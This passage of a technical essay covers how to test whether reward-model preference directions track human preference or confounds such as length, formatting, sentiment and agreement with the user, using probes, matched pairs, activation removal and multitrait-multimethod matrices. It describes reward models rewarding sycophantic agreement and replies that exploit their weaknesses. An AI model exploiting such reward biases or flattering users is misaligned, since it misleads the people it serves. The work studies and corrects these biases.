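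Huo and colleagues also checked whether classifier accuracy predicted something outside the reward models. They trained a language model with each of ten reward models and measured how often its replies beat its replies from before training. For every property, the correlation between classifier accuracy and win rate was above 0.8. The result is promising, but with ten models a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The reward models were also not very independent, since they came from two language models and five amounts of preference data. More data could have improved both accuracy and win rate without the properties being responsible.

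A related method, inference-time probing, measures how close a reply's activation is to clusters of examples for each property. Closeness shows only that the reply resembles the examples, although Huo and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the reward relies on that property. Distance from the clusters may still help detect unfamiliar replies. When Huo and colleagues discarded training replies far from every cluster, the trained model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% without discarding and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

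In an earlier study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried to check feedback probes against a more independent source. They trained three small language models to write positive film reviews, basing the reward on a dictionary in which people had rated words from extremely negative to extremely positive. They fitted probes to estimate this feedback from features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the activations. Separately, GPT-4 described the features and picked out those relevant to the task.

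The two routes agreed to some extent. When a probe predicted strongly positive feedback, the features that GPT-4 had picked were active 14 to 20% of the time, compared with 4 to 9% for the average feature. Removing these features lowered the reward in two of the three models and left it unchanged in the third. But the probes' estimates agreed poorly with the dictionary. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.02 and 0.09. Even at 0.09, the probes would put two words in the right order only about 55% of the time. They usually got the sign right, for 76 to 92% of words depending on the model and on whether the word was positive or negative. The probes could therefore separate praise from criticism, but they couldn't rank degrees of praise, and a preference score needs that ranking.

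In another experiment, probes reached at least 99.8% accuracy on models trained with human preference data or examples of toxic text. The probes' labels came from differences between the same activations that the probes took as input, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that the models had learned what people prefer.

### What agreement can't exclude

If directions fitted to different datasets in different models give similar scores, the scores probably don't come from a quirk of one fitting method or one group of raters. The developer then has good reason to think they measure something general, and can use one direction in place of another on similar replies. But agreement doesn't show what they measure. If length is the only thing two scores share, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with length, so two scores that each correlate 0.8 with length would correlate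 0.64 with each other even if neither measured preference.

The best datasets to compare are therefore those whose confounds differ. LMArena's voters rewarded flippant jokes and HH-RLHF's raters penalised them, so a taste for such jokes can't explain agreement between directions fitted to these two datasets. The directions could still agree because both groups mistook a confident tone for accuracy. Adding more datasets wouldn't reveal that mistake if every group of raters made it. Detecting it requires a separate measure of confidence, or pairs of replies that differ only in how confident they sound.

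## Separating preference from length, style and sentiment

Agreement between two directions can't establish what they measure, so a developer also has to test rival explanations, such as length, directly. There are five main ways to do this. The easiest is to compare the direction with a simple rule, and the most demanding is to remove the confound from the model's activations and examine what is left.

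### Surface rules and matched pairs

If a direction predicts people's choices no better than the rule "pick the longer reply", its accuracy gives no reason to think it measures anything other than length. Beating that rule is only weak evidence that the direction separates preference from length. The score 0.8q + 0.6l from the simplified model of quality and length still depends on length, but it would beat the rule for any raters who cared mainly about quality.

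Matched pairs are a better test. If two replies A and B have the same length, length cancels when the developer subtracts their scores:

s_A − s_B = 0.8(q_A − q_B)

On pairs of replies matched for length, a direction that measured only length would do no better than chance, so good accuracy is evidence that the direction measures something more. But matched pairs can't be used to measure how much the direction relies on length, because length adds the same amount to both replies' scores. If q is quality and l is length, the scores 0.8q + 0.6l and 0.8q would rank every matched pair the same way. To distinguish them, a developer needs pairs in which the better reply is shorter.

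RM-Bench, a common test set for reward models, tests whether formatting can outweigh correctness. Each prompt comes with correct and incorrect replies in several styles. The correct reply has fancier formatting than the incorrect one in the Easy split, matching formatting in the Normal split and plainer formatting in the Hard split. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reward models derived from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 88.1% accuracy on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard, so formatting alone was enough to push the average below chance.

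The most affected model, Tulu, scored 91.9% on Easy, 73.8% on Normal and 33.9% on Hard. If its score differences follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each split, the correct reply leads by 1.40 standard deviations on Easy and 0.64 on Normal, and trails by 0.42 on Hard. Better formatting then adds about 0.9 standard deviations to a reply's lead and being correct adds only 0.5 to 0.6, which the Normal split alone would not have shown.

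Both kinds of pair test only the property that whoever built them thought to match or oppose. For example, replies with the same formatting can still differ in how confident they sound.

### Partial correlation

When people have rated replies of many different lengths, a developer can adjust for length statistically. The partial correlation estimates how strongly scores s and ratings y would correlate among replies of equal length l:

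r_sy·l = (r_sy − r_sl·r_yl) / √((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_yl²))

Suppose scores and ratings correlate at 0.40, scores and length at 0.60, and ratings and length at 0.30. The partial correlation between scores and ratings, controlling for length, is (0.40 − 0.18)/√(0.64 × 0.91), or about 0.29, so length explains some but not all of their agreement.

The partial correlation formula assumes that relationships are linear and that the developer has measured the confound well, which is easy for length and hard for tone. Suppose a direction measures only cheerfulness. Its scores correlate 0.8 with how cheerful replies are, and human ratings correlate 0.5 with cheerfulness. If nothing else connects the scores to the ratings, they correlate 0.40 with each other. With a perfect measure of cheerfulness, the partial correlation is 0. If the developer instead measures cheerfulness by counting cheerful words,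 with a reliability of 0.5, the correlations with measured cheerfulness shrink to 0.57 and 0.35, and the partial correlation is 0.26. The direction would then seem to measure some preference beyond cheerfulness when it doesn't.

A developer who wants the best reply to one prompt also needs to measure the correlation between reward and length within each prompt, because a correction can shrink it across all replies without shrinking it within prompts. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a curve of reward against length and subtract it. *One Bias After Another* reports how this worked when five reward models each ranked 64 replies per prompt. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when pooled over all prompts, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.116.

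### Editing one property at a time

Statistical adjustment is limited to existing replies. A developer can instead rewrite a reply to change one property and keep the rest the same, so that any change in the score is caused by the edit.

Some edits change little besides the feature being tested. Sun and colleagues removed the Markdown formatting from replies without changing the words. They also added small markers of politeness to the rejected replies in a test set, which lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a broader edit, in which a language model reworded every reply while keeping its meaning. The reward models' preferences persisted, so they probably did not depend on particular phrases. But rewording leaves much of a reply's length and tone in place, so this result is little evidence of whether the preferences depended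 on either.

Length is hard to edit cleanly because the extra words also add content, which may be a helpful explanation or a mistake. Rewrites by a language model can also share features unrelated to the intended change. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate component of BiasReducer to capture whatever their rewrites had in common, so that it would not end up in the measure of length or confidence.

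### Removing length from five reward models

Fein and colleagues combined edits with removal. They tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and the older DeBERTa model. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K maths problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model expand each correct solution to about 477 words, keeping the final answer the same.

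Their length direction p was the difference of means between the long and short correct solutions. They added an adjustable strength α, normally 1, to the usual removal formula:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

To remove several properties at once, they first made the directions orthogonal and then subtracted the component along each.

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

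| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa picked the correct maths solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was long, but only about as often as chance when it was short. After length was removed, its accuracy on long correct solutions also fell to about chance, so the 83.7% came almost entirely from length. The four newer models had the opposite problem. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for long replies, and the models often scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. Removing length closed most of the accuracy gap between long and short correct solutions in three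 of the four, and made no significant difference in Skywork Llama 8B. Accuracy on short correct solutions hardly changed except in DeBERTa, where it fell by 3.7 points.

On RewardBench2, a collection of varied prompts, this removal caused the drop from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa's reward-length correlation described earlier. The AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Before the removal, it had therefore tended to give longer replies higher rewards, even though it penalised the longer version of a given maths solution. Both can be true because longer replies to ordinary prompts are often better, and some prompts get both longer and better replies. But a developer who had seen only the correlation might have added a length penalty to a model that, at least in maths, already penalised length too much.

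Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after removal. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss, because their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points. DeBERTa's accuracy had little room to fall, since it scored 26.4% and guessing gets about 25%. The other four models lost 0.65 points on average, and the AllenAI model lost 1.9.

They also checked how removal affects the choice of the best reply out of 64. On 807 new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, a badly biased model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On 512 general prompts, they used a new length direction, fitted to the longest and shortest replies to other prompts. The average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. An automated judge that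 adjusts for length preferred the replies chosen after removal to those chosen before it 51.1% of the time on average, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model.

The result was clearer for expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction for doubt, the penalty was at most 1.8 points in any model, and DeBERTa slightly favoured the hedged answers.

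### Removal edits the preference direction itself

In a standard reward model the score is w·h plus a constant, so full removal at the last activation gives

w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p) = (w − p(p·w))·h

The developer can therefore leave the activations alone and replace w with

w′ = w − p(p·w)

Removing a confound from the activation produces the same scores as correcting the preference direction for it, so the developer needs to do only one. *HARVE* (2026) describes this repair as a geometric edit of the reward head.

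If w and p are orthogonal, then p·w = 0 and removing p leaves w unchanged, however accurately p predicts length. If p comes from a difference of means, w′ gives long and short replies the same average score in the data used to fit p. The averages can still differ for other replies, which is one reason the correlations on RewardBench2 did not go to zero.

In the simplified model, removal can also fix a problem that balanced data could not. There the biased labels gave the direction 0.4u_q + 0.3u_l, and the quality and length directions overlapped with a cosine of 0.3. Removing u_l subtracts (0.12 + 0.3)u_l and leaves

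w′ = 0.4u_q − 0.12u_l = 0.4(u_q − 0.3u_l)

This direction's score has no length component. To find the direction, the developer needs a clean estimate of u_l, but real estimates are never perfectly clean.

The equivalence holds only for a linear head applied to the last activation. Removing the confound at an earlier layer alters the activation that the remaining layers process, and those layers may rebuild the confound from other information or respond unexpectedly.

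### Why agreement and model style resisted removal

Reward models also favour replies that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and measured how often the model then scored that answer highest. They looked separately at wrong suggestions on questions the model could already answer, and at correct suggestions on questions it could not.

Removing a direction for agreement mostly failed to reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions without also reducing acceptance of correct ones. On one set of questions, Skywork Qwen 8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its acceptance of correct ones also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on maths questions, acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while acceptance of wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

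Some loss of useful agreement was unavoidable. On questions that the model gets wrong by itself, only the user's suggestion indicates the right answer, and a score unaffected by suggestions will miss it. The AllenAI result is more troubling because the model accepted more wrong suggestions. A model unaffected by suggestions would have kept its own correct answers, so the direction did not isolate agreement.

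Agreement is hard to correct for because whether it is good or bad depends on whether the user is right. A linear score adds the same amount for agreement in either case, and removing the agreement direction takes that same amount away. A correction would need a direction that distinguishes justified from unjustified agreement, and Fein and colleagues found no clean one. Their classifiers for telling the two apart had AUCs between 0.491 and 0.771, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For length, the same kind of classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on the AllenAI model, which fell to 0.509 after they removed a single direction.

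Their other difficult case was the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a reply was under one model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured replies typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Classifiers could partly detect style in the activations (AUC 0.659 to 0.850), and removing one direction did not reliably make it harder to detect, so the signal probably lies along many directions. It's also unclear how much of the signal is a confound, because the analysis did not control for quality, and replies typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be better than replies typical of the older Llama 2 models.

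### Sparse features, neurons and edited reward heads

Three other methods from 2026 aim at a narrower target than a difference of means, or choose the target differently.

SteerRM works on features from sparse autoencoders. Sun and colleagues ran 500 replies through each reward model with and without Markdown and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set those features to zero and rebuilt the activations without them. The most relevant features were mainly in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense because Markdown is a surface property of the text.

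In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the individual neurons whose activity correlated most with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixed each at its median value. This affected less than 2% of neurons.

BiasReducer edits only the reward head. For each of seven properties, including length, formatting, confidence and emoji, Liu and colleagues trained a coordinate z to track the property and computed C, the covariance between the activations and z. The edited head is

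w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With p = C/|C| and λ = 1, this is the removal formula again. It makes the covariance between the new score and z equal to w′·C, which is zero. That choice of direction matters a great deal. When they used the autoencoder's own output vector for each property instead of C, the average gains on their three benchmarks were only about 0.5 points, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0.

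BiasReducer selects the properties that most affect scores on each new dataset, without using preference labels. Combining several edits raised average accuracy over five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard split, from 32.8% to 50.8% on LMArena pairs in which style and preference conflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a third benchmark. Retraining the models with the better of two existing methods raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

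Those are large gains for such a simple edit, but in two of the three benchmarks, every pair gives the worse reply the more appealing style. A head that penalized good formatting would also do well on them. Ruling this out requires the Easy split of RM-Bench. If style no longer affects the score, accuracy should be about the same on Easy and Hard, and higher accuracy on Hard means the correction has gone too far. The table applies this check to the methods with results on both splits. "Length calibration" is the method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues, as tested by Shinoda and colleagues.

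| Correction and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 41.9 → 29.5 |
| SteerRM features from Skywork, applied to Tulu | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 58.0 → −8.1 |
| Neurons, GRM 2B | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 41.0 → 38.6 |
| Neurons, FsfairX | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 38.6 → 39.9 |
| Length calibration, GRM 2B | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 41.0 → 2.6 |
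| Length calibration, FsfairX | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 38.6 → −20.4 |

SteerRM removed a little under a third of the gap and lowered the score on the Normal split by about one point. The neuron method avoided the usual trade-off between biased and unbiased pairs on this benchmark, as Shinoda and colleagues claim it does, but largely because it changed very little. Length calibration brought GRM close to neutral and lowered its Normal score by 1.3 points, but the same procedure made FsfairX strongly prefer the plainer reply.

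Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because they subtracted the same vector from every reply at each chosen layer instead of removing each reply's own component along it. At the last activation, subtracting a fixed vector would lower all scores equally and leave every ranking unchanged. Accuracy probably collapsed because the subtraction pushed activations at earlier layers outside their normal range. Fein and colleagues removed each reply's component along a difference-of-means direction and lost less than a point on average.

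### The evidence on sentiment is thin

None of these removal studies tested a direction for sentiment. The closest is Sun and colleagues' experiment on politeness, which differs from positive feeling. In that experiment, SteerRM raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.0%.

Two other sources suggest that sentiment can affect reward. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models score single words with positive associations above negative ones, and that in eight of ten models the score was more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. However, the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, so a positive word was a better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict which messages would get a "love" reaction. The replies it scored highest were warm, emotional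 and often farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Its training labels themselves favoured warmth, so this result doesn't settle whether ordinary preference labels do.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) used shoe reviews labelled by sentiment. Sentiment was the correct answer in that experiment, and the shortcut was whether a review mentioned colour or size.

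A proper test would vary sentiment and quality independently. For example, people could ask for opinions on good and bad business plans, and each plan could get one encouraging and one discouraging reply. The encouraging reply is better for good plans and worse for bad ones, but a direction that measured sentiment would score it higher for both. None of these studies has run this test on a preference direction.

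### Logical validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran a test with this structure on validity and plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. They wrote 1,280 short arguments that crossed the two properties, so some valid arguments concluded that dogs are cats and some invalid ones concluded that dogs are canines.

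Qwen2.5-32B judged validity with the following accuracy when it answered without reasoning first:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausible conclusions raised accuracy by 39.1 points when the argument was valid and lowered it by 30.5 points when it was invalid, an average effect of about 35 points. Overall accuracy was 81.6%, but it would have been near 99% on a test set with only true conclusions from valid arguments and false conclusions from invalid ones.

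Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted difference-of-means directions for validity and plausibility. The cosine similarity between them was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two unrelated distinctions. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations often flipped the model's judgment of validity, and adding the validity direction could likewise flip its judgment of plausibility. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, plausibility tended to affect accuracy more when the two directions were more similar.

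Part of the similarity may arise because the directions were built from arguments grouped by the model's own verdicts rather than by the correct answers. From the accuracies above, about 70% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The validity direction would therefore pick up some plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because the directions were about as similar when the models reasoned step by step, which removed most of the bias. The directions may also be similar because "valid" and "true" are both forms of approval, and both directions partly represent approval in general.

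A preference direction could have the same problem with confidence or warmth. The four-cell table shows how often the overlap leads to a wrong judgement, which the cosine alone does not show. The problem may also be partly reversible. Bertolazzi and colleagues added a vector for the difference between the two tasks, which reduced the average effect of plausibility in Qwen2.5 from 35 points to 7 while accuracy rose slightly.

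### Can removal delete real preference?

The main objection to removal is that longer or more confident replies are often better, so deleting length or confidence may delete preference as well. It can, and the simplified model shows how. Let the quality and length directions be orthogonal, and let the original score be 0.8q + 0.6l. Suppose a developer builds the length direction from long and short replies that differ by 1 in length but also by 0.5 in quality. The direction is then p = 0.45u_q + 0.89u_l, and removing it leaves

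w′ = 0.4u_q − 0.2u_l

The edit halved the weight on quality and replaced the score's bias towards long replies with a bias against them. The score still correlates better with quality than before (0.89 instead of 0.8), so the edit helped somewhat overall.

The experiments contain several cases of this, including FsfairX after length calibration and Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on the Normal split fell from 73.8% to 63.4% when the edit used formatting features chosen on the Skywork model. The two responses in each of those pairs have the same formatting, so the edit must have damaged the model's judgement of content. When the features were chosen on Tulu itself, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

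Fein and colleagues found the same pattern for confidence. They added a low, medium or high confidence label to answers and measured how strongly each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its having picked the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork Llama 8B, whose preference for confidence had been partly justified. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged at 0.353. At a strength of α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero in both models, as expected from the formula w′·p = (1 − α)(w·p), which changes sign when α exceeds 1.

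The developer's choice of examples matters as much as strength. *HARVE* estimates its directions only from pairs in which the reward model preferred the reply that exploits a weakness. The difference within each pair therefore has a positive dot product with w, and so does the average difference, even if the property has no general effect on the reward. Removing that average direction can then remove a part of w unrelated to the property. *HARVE* guards against this by testing the edited model on other categories of reply.

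The objection is a good reason to test every correction, but not to avoid corrections. The length direction from maths solutions did little damage, probably because both versions of each solution were correct. BiasReducer limits the strength of each edit according to how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an unedited reward model, its replies grew from 274 to 331 words on average. With the edited reward model, they grew to 285 words, and an independent model rated their quality slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29.

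An alternative is to separate the confound while training the reward model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the activation into two parts, let the reward head use only one of them, and penalise the other for containing anything that predicts people's choices. They report that the reward model becomes less sensitive to length and agreement. But if raters favoured long replies, length predicts their choices, so the penalty would seem to push information about length into the part the head uses.

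Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a developer who has a measure of a confound such as length, style or sentiment can separate it from preference. Without that measure, separating them requires several raters who all care about the intended qualities, with no single shortcut that all of them share.

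## The multitrait-multimethod matrix, worked through

Testing a preference direction separately against human ratings, length and sentiment gives results that are hard to compare. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed putting all the correlations in one table that covers several traits, each measured by several methods. A developer can then see whether two measures of preference correlate more strongly with each other than either does with length.

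Campbell and Fiske start from the idea that every score reflects both a trait and the procedure for measuring it. They call the procedure's contribution method variance. In an early example from 1920, Edward Thorndike found it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. The raters had probably formed a general impression of each teacher and let it affect every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. But the correlation alone can't prove a halo effect, because intelligent teachers might really have better voices. Researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods to separate the two explanations.

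### The blocks and the four criteria

Each entry in the matrix is a correlation between two measures, and its meaning depends on what the two have in common.

| What the two measures share | Name of the entries | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Reliability diagonal | Monomethod |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Monomethod |
| Trait only | Validity diagonal | Heteromethod |
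| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | Heteromethod |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate significantly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than either measure's correlations with measures that share neither its trait nor its method.
3. It should also be higher than either measure's correlations with other traits measured by the same method.
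4. The traits should be related in the same pattern in every triangle. If preference goes with length more than with sentiment in one triangle, it should do so in the others.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, although it may seem too obvious to need stating. In one study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence and 0.46 with an objective measure of effort, so the ratings were no better a guide to intelligence than to effort.

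### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 1,000 replies, four to each of 250 prompts, and measures preference (P), length (L) and sentiment (S) in two ways. Method 1 uses each reply's projection onto a direction in a language model, with a separate direction for each trait. Method 2 uses measures from outside the model, which are people's ratings of how much they like each reply (P), a token count (L), and other people's ratings of how positive the reply sounds (S). Projection scores may not be comparable across prompts, so the developer subtracts each prompt's average from every measure before computing correlations.

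| | P1 | L1 | S1 | P2 | L2 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: preference direction | (0.85) | | | | | |
| L1: length direction | 0.55 | (0.95) | | | | |
| S1: sentiment direction | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | |
| P2: human rating | **0.35** | 0.18 | 0.12 | (0.70) | | |
| L2: token count | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.15 | 0.20 | (1.00) | |
| S2: rated positivity | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.80) |

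The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones are the validity diagonal.

All three traits converge. The weakest correlation on the validity diagonal, between the preference direction and human ratings, is 0.35 (95% confidence interval about 0.29 to 0.41). A developer who had computed only this correlation could reasonably think that the direction works.

The preference direction fails the comparison with the other traits. It correlates 0.50 with token count, so it tracks length better than it tracks what people like. The 0.15 gap between the two correlations is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to sampling error. Length and sentiment pass the same test easily, with validity values of 0.90 and 0.70 against highest competing values of 0.50 and 0.30, respectively.

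Preference also fails the comparison within its own method. The preference direction correlates 0.55 with the length direction and 0.45 with the sentiment direction, both above 0.35. This failure is less serious, because Campbell and Fiske thought it was probably typical of psychological tests. The human ratings pass, since they correlate only 0.20 with token count and 0.15 with rated positivity.

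The fourth criterion mostly holds. Among the directions, preference and length correlate most strongly (0.55), then preference and sentiment (0.45), then length and sentiment (0.20). The correlations among the outside measures follow the same order (0.20, 0.15, 0.05), as do those in the triangle below the validity diagonal (0.50, 0.30, 0.05). The triangle above the diagonal departs from this order because the sentiment direction correlates 0.15 with token count and 0.12 with human ratings, a difference well within sampling error. With just three traits, though, two triangles would match by chance one time in six, so a match is weak evidence.

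*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fifth check, which compares the average size of the correlations between traits under each method. In this example the average is 0.40 among the directions and 0.13 among the outside measures. The correlations follow the same pattern under both methods but are about three times as strong among the directions, so the directions are much harder to tell apart than the properties they stand for.

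Unreliable human ratings don't fully explain the poor result for preference. Random errors in the ratings weaken the 0.35 more than they weaken a correlation with an exact token count, but after correcting for attenuation, the agreement with human ratings is 0.45, still below the 0.54 agreement with token count.

### Where the length comes from

The raters may like longer replies, in which case a good preference direction should correlate with length. Human ratings correlate 0.20 with token count, or 0.24 after correction for the ratings' unreliability. A perfect measure of what these raters reward, including any taste for length, would therefore correlate 0.24 with token count. The direction's corrected correlation is 0.54, so it gives length too much weight even if the developer counts length as part of preference.

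The preference direction may correlate with the length direction because it contains length itself or because all directions in this model share some effect. Campbell and Fiske estimate method variance by comparing a correlation within one method with its counterpart across methods. The preference direction correlates 0.55 with the length direction and 0.50 with token count, so sharing a method adds only 0.05. Most of the correlation therefore comes from length itself, and a direction fitted to the same pairs in another model would probably also correlate with length.

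For sentiment, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.30, or 0.51 and 0.36 after correction for unreliability. The two directions share something besides rated positivity, possibly an enthusiastic style that the model represents much as it represents positive feeling. Taking the directions from a different layer or model could help here.

The direction still carries some preference signal despite these problems. With length held constant, its partial correlation with human ratings is about 0.29. The table shows the results when the developer uses a regression to subtract first the part of the score that token count predicts, and then the part that token count and rated positivity predict together.

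| Correlation of the preference score with | Original score | Token count subtracted | Both subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Token count | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rated positivity | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Length direction | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment direction | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Correcting only for length, the largest confound, produces a score that correlates slightly more with positive sentiment than with human ratings. A developer thinking only about length would miss this second confound. After subtracting both, the score correlates more with human ratings than with length or sentiment, but it explains only about 7% of the variation in ratings, down from 12%. That might still be useful for picking the best of several replies, though it is a weak basis for training a model.

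### What the verdict depends on

The sample of replies can change the result. Suppose the developer repeats the study with replies whose lengths vary half as much, and the measures are otherwise unchanged. The direction's correlation with token count falls from 0.50 to 0.28, but its correlation with human ratings falls only from 0.35 to 0.31, so the same direction now seems to track preference slightly better than length. Campbell and Fiske warn about this problem and consider it most serious when a sample restricts some traits more than others. A matrix computed on short chat replies is therefore poor evidence about a direction that will score essays.

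The result also depends on what the developer counts as a trait. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with a test of social intelligence that had separate parts for memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they treated the parts as three methods of measuring social intelligence, the test failed, because the parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, less than they did with parts of a general intelligence test that differed in both trait and method. They then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. In this arrangement, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity.

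One tester may want to eliminate a tendency, such as sensitivity to length, that another wants to measure. This is another reason to define the intended preference before computing the matrix.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two measures of a trait might not converge at all. Both methods may fail to measure the trait. One of them may measure something else, in which case a high correlation elsewhere in the matrix can hint at what it measures. Or the trait may not be a single thing, which is a serious possibility for preference because an average rating can combine the tastes of people who want opposite things.

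### Splitting scores into trait, method and error

Reading a matrix by eye becomes difficult when it has dozens of entries. Psychologists have tried to replace the criteria with a statistical model in which each score has three sources:

x = trait + method + error

For a preference direction, the trait would be how much people like the reply, the method would be whatever affects all directions in that model, and the error would be random. The aim is to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores.

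A simplified case shows how this works and why it often fails. Suppose a share A of every measure's variance comes from its trait and a share B from its method. Any two traits correlate at f and any two methods at g. The model then predicts these correlations:

same trait, different methods = A + gB

different traits, same method = fA + B

different traits, different methods = fA + gB

Suppose the observed values are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. There are four unknowns and three equations, and quite different solutions fit perfectly:

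| | Trait share (A) | Method share (B) | Correlation between traits (f) | Correlation between methods (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Second solution | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0.50 |

The measures mostly reflect their traits in the first solution and their methods in the second. Both solutions leave 30% for error, so measuring reliability wouldn't help choose between them. Statisticians call such a model "not identified".

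Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon had attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that this factor could be real competence in both subjects, but could equally come from things the two kinds of question shared, such as the multiple-choice format. Distinguishing these explanations would require methods that differed more from each other and traits that were more independent.

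The full model lets every measure depend on its trait and method to a different degree. That removes the exact tie, but the invented matrix is too small to estimate the model. Three traits and two methods give 15 correlations for 16 unknowns: 12 weights, three correlations between traits and one between methods. A third method would give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

Marsh and colleagues report that, even with large matrices, the estimation often fails to converge or produces impossible negative variances, including on simulated data built to fit the model. Researchers therefore simplify the model, for example by assuming that methods are uncorrelated or by leaving out one method factor, but they haven't agreed on which version to use.

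Marsh and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the decomposition. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimate the correlations between these combinations corrected for random error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's criteria on those correlations with proper standard errors. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 school students, with five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five subjects. For a preference direction, the indicators could be directions fitted to separate samples of preference pairs. This approach seems more promising because a developer mainly needs to know whether the direction tracks preference better than it tracks length, which doesn't require dividing the variance into shares.

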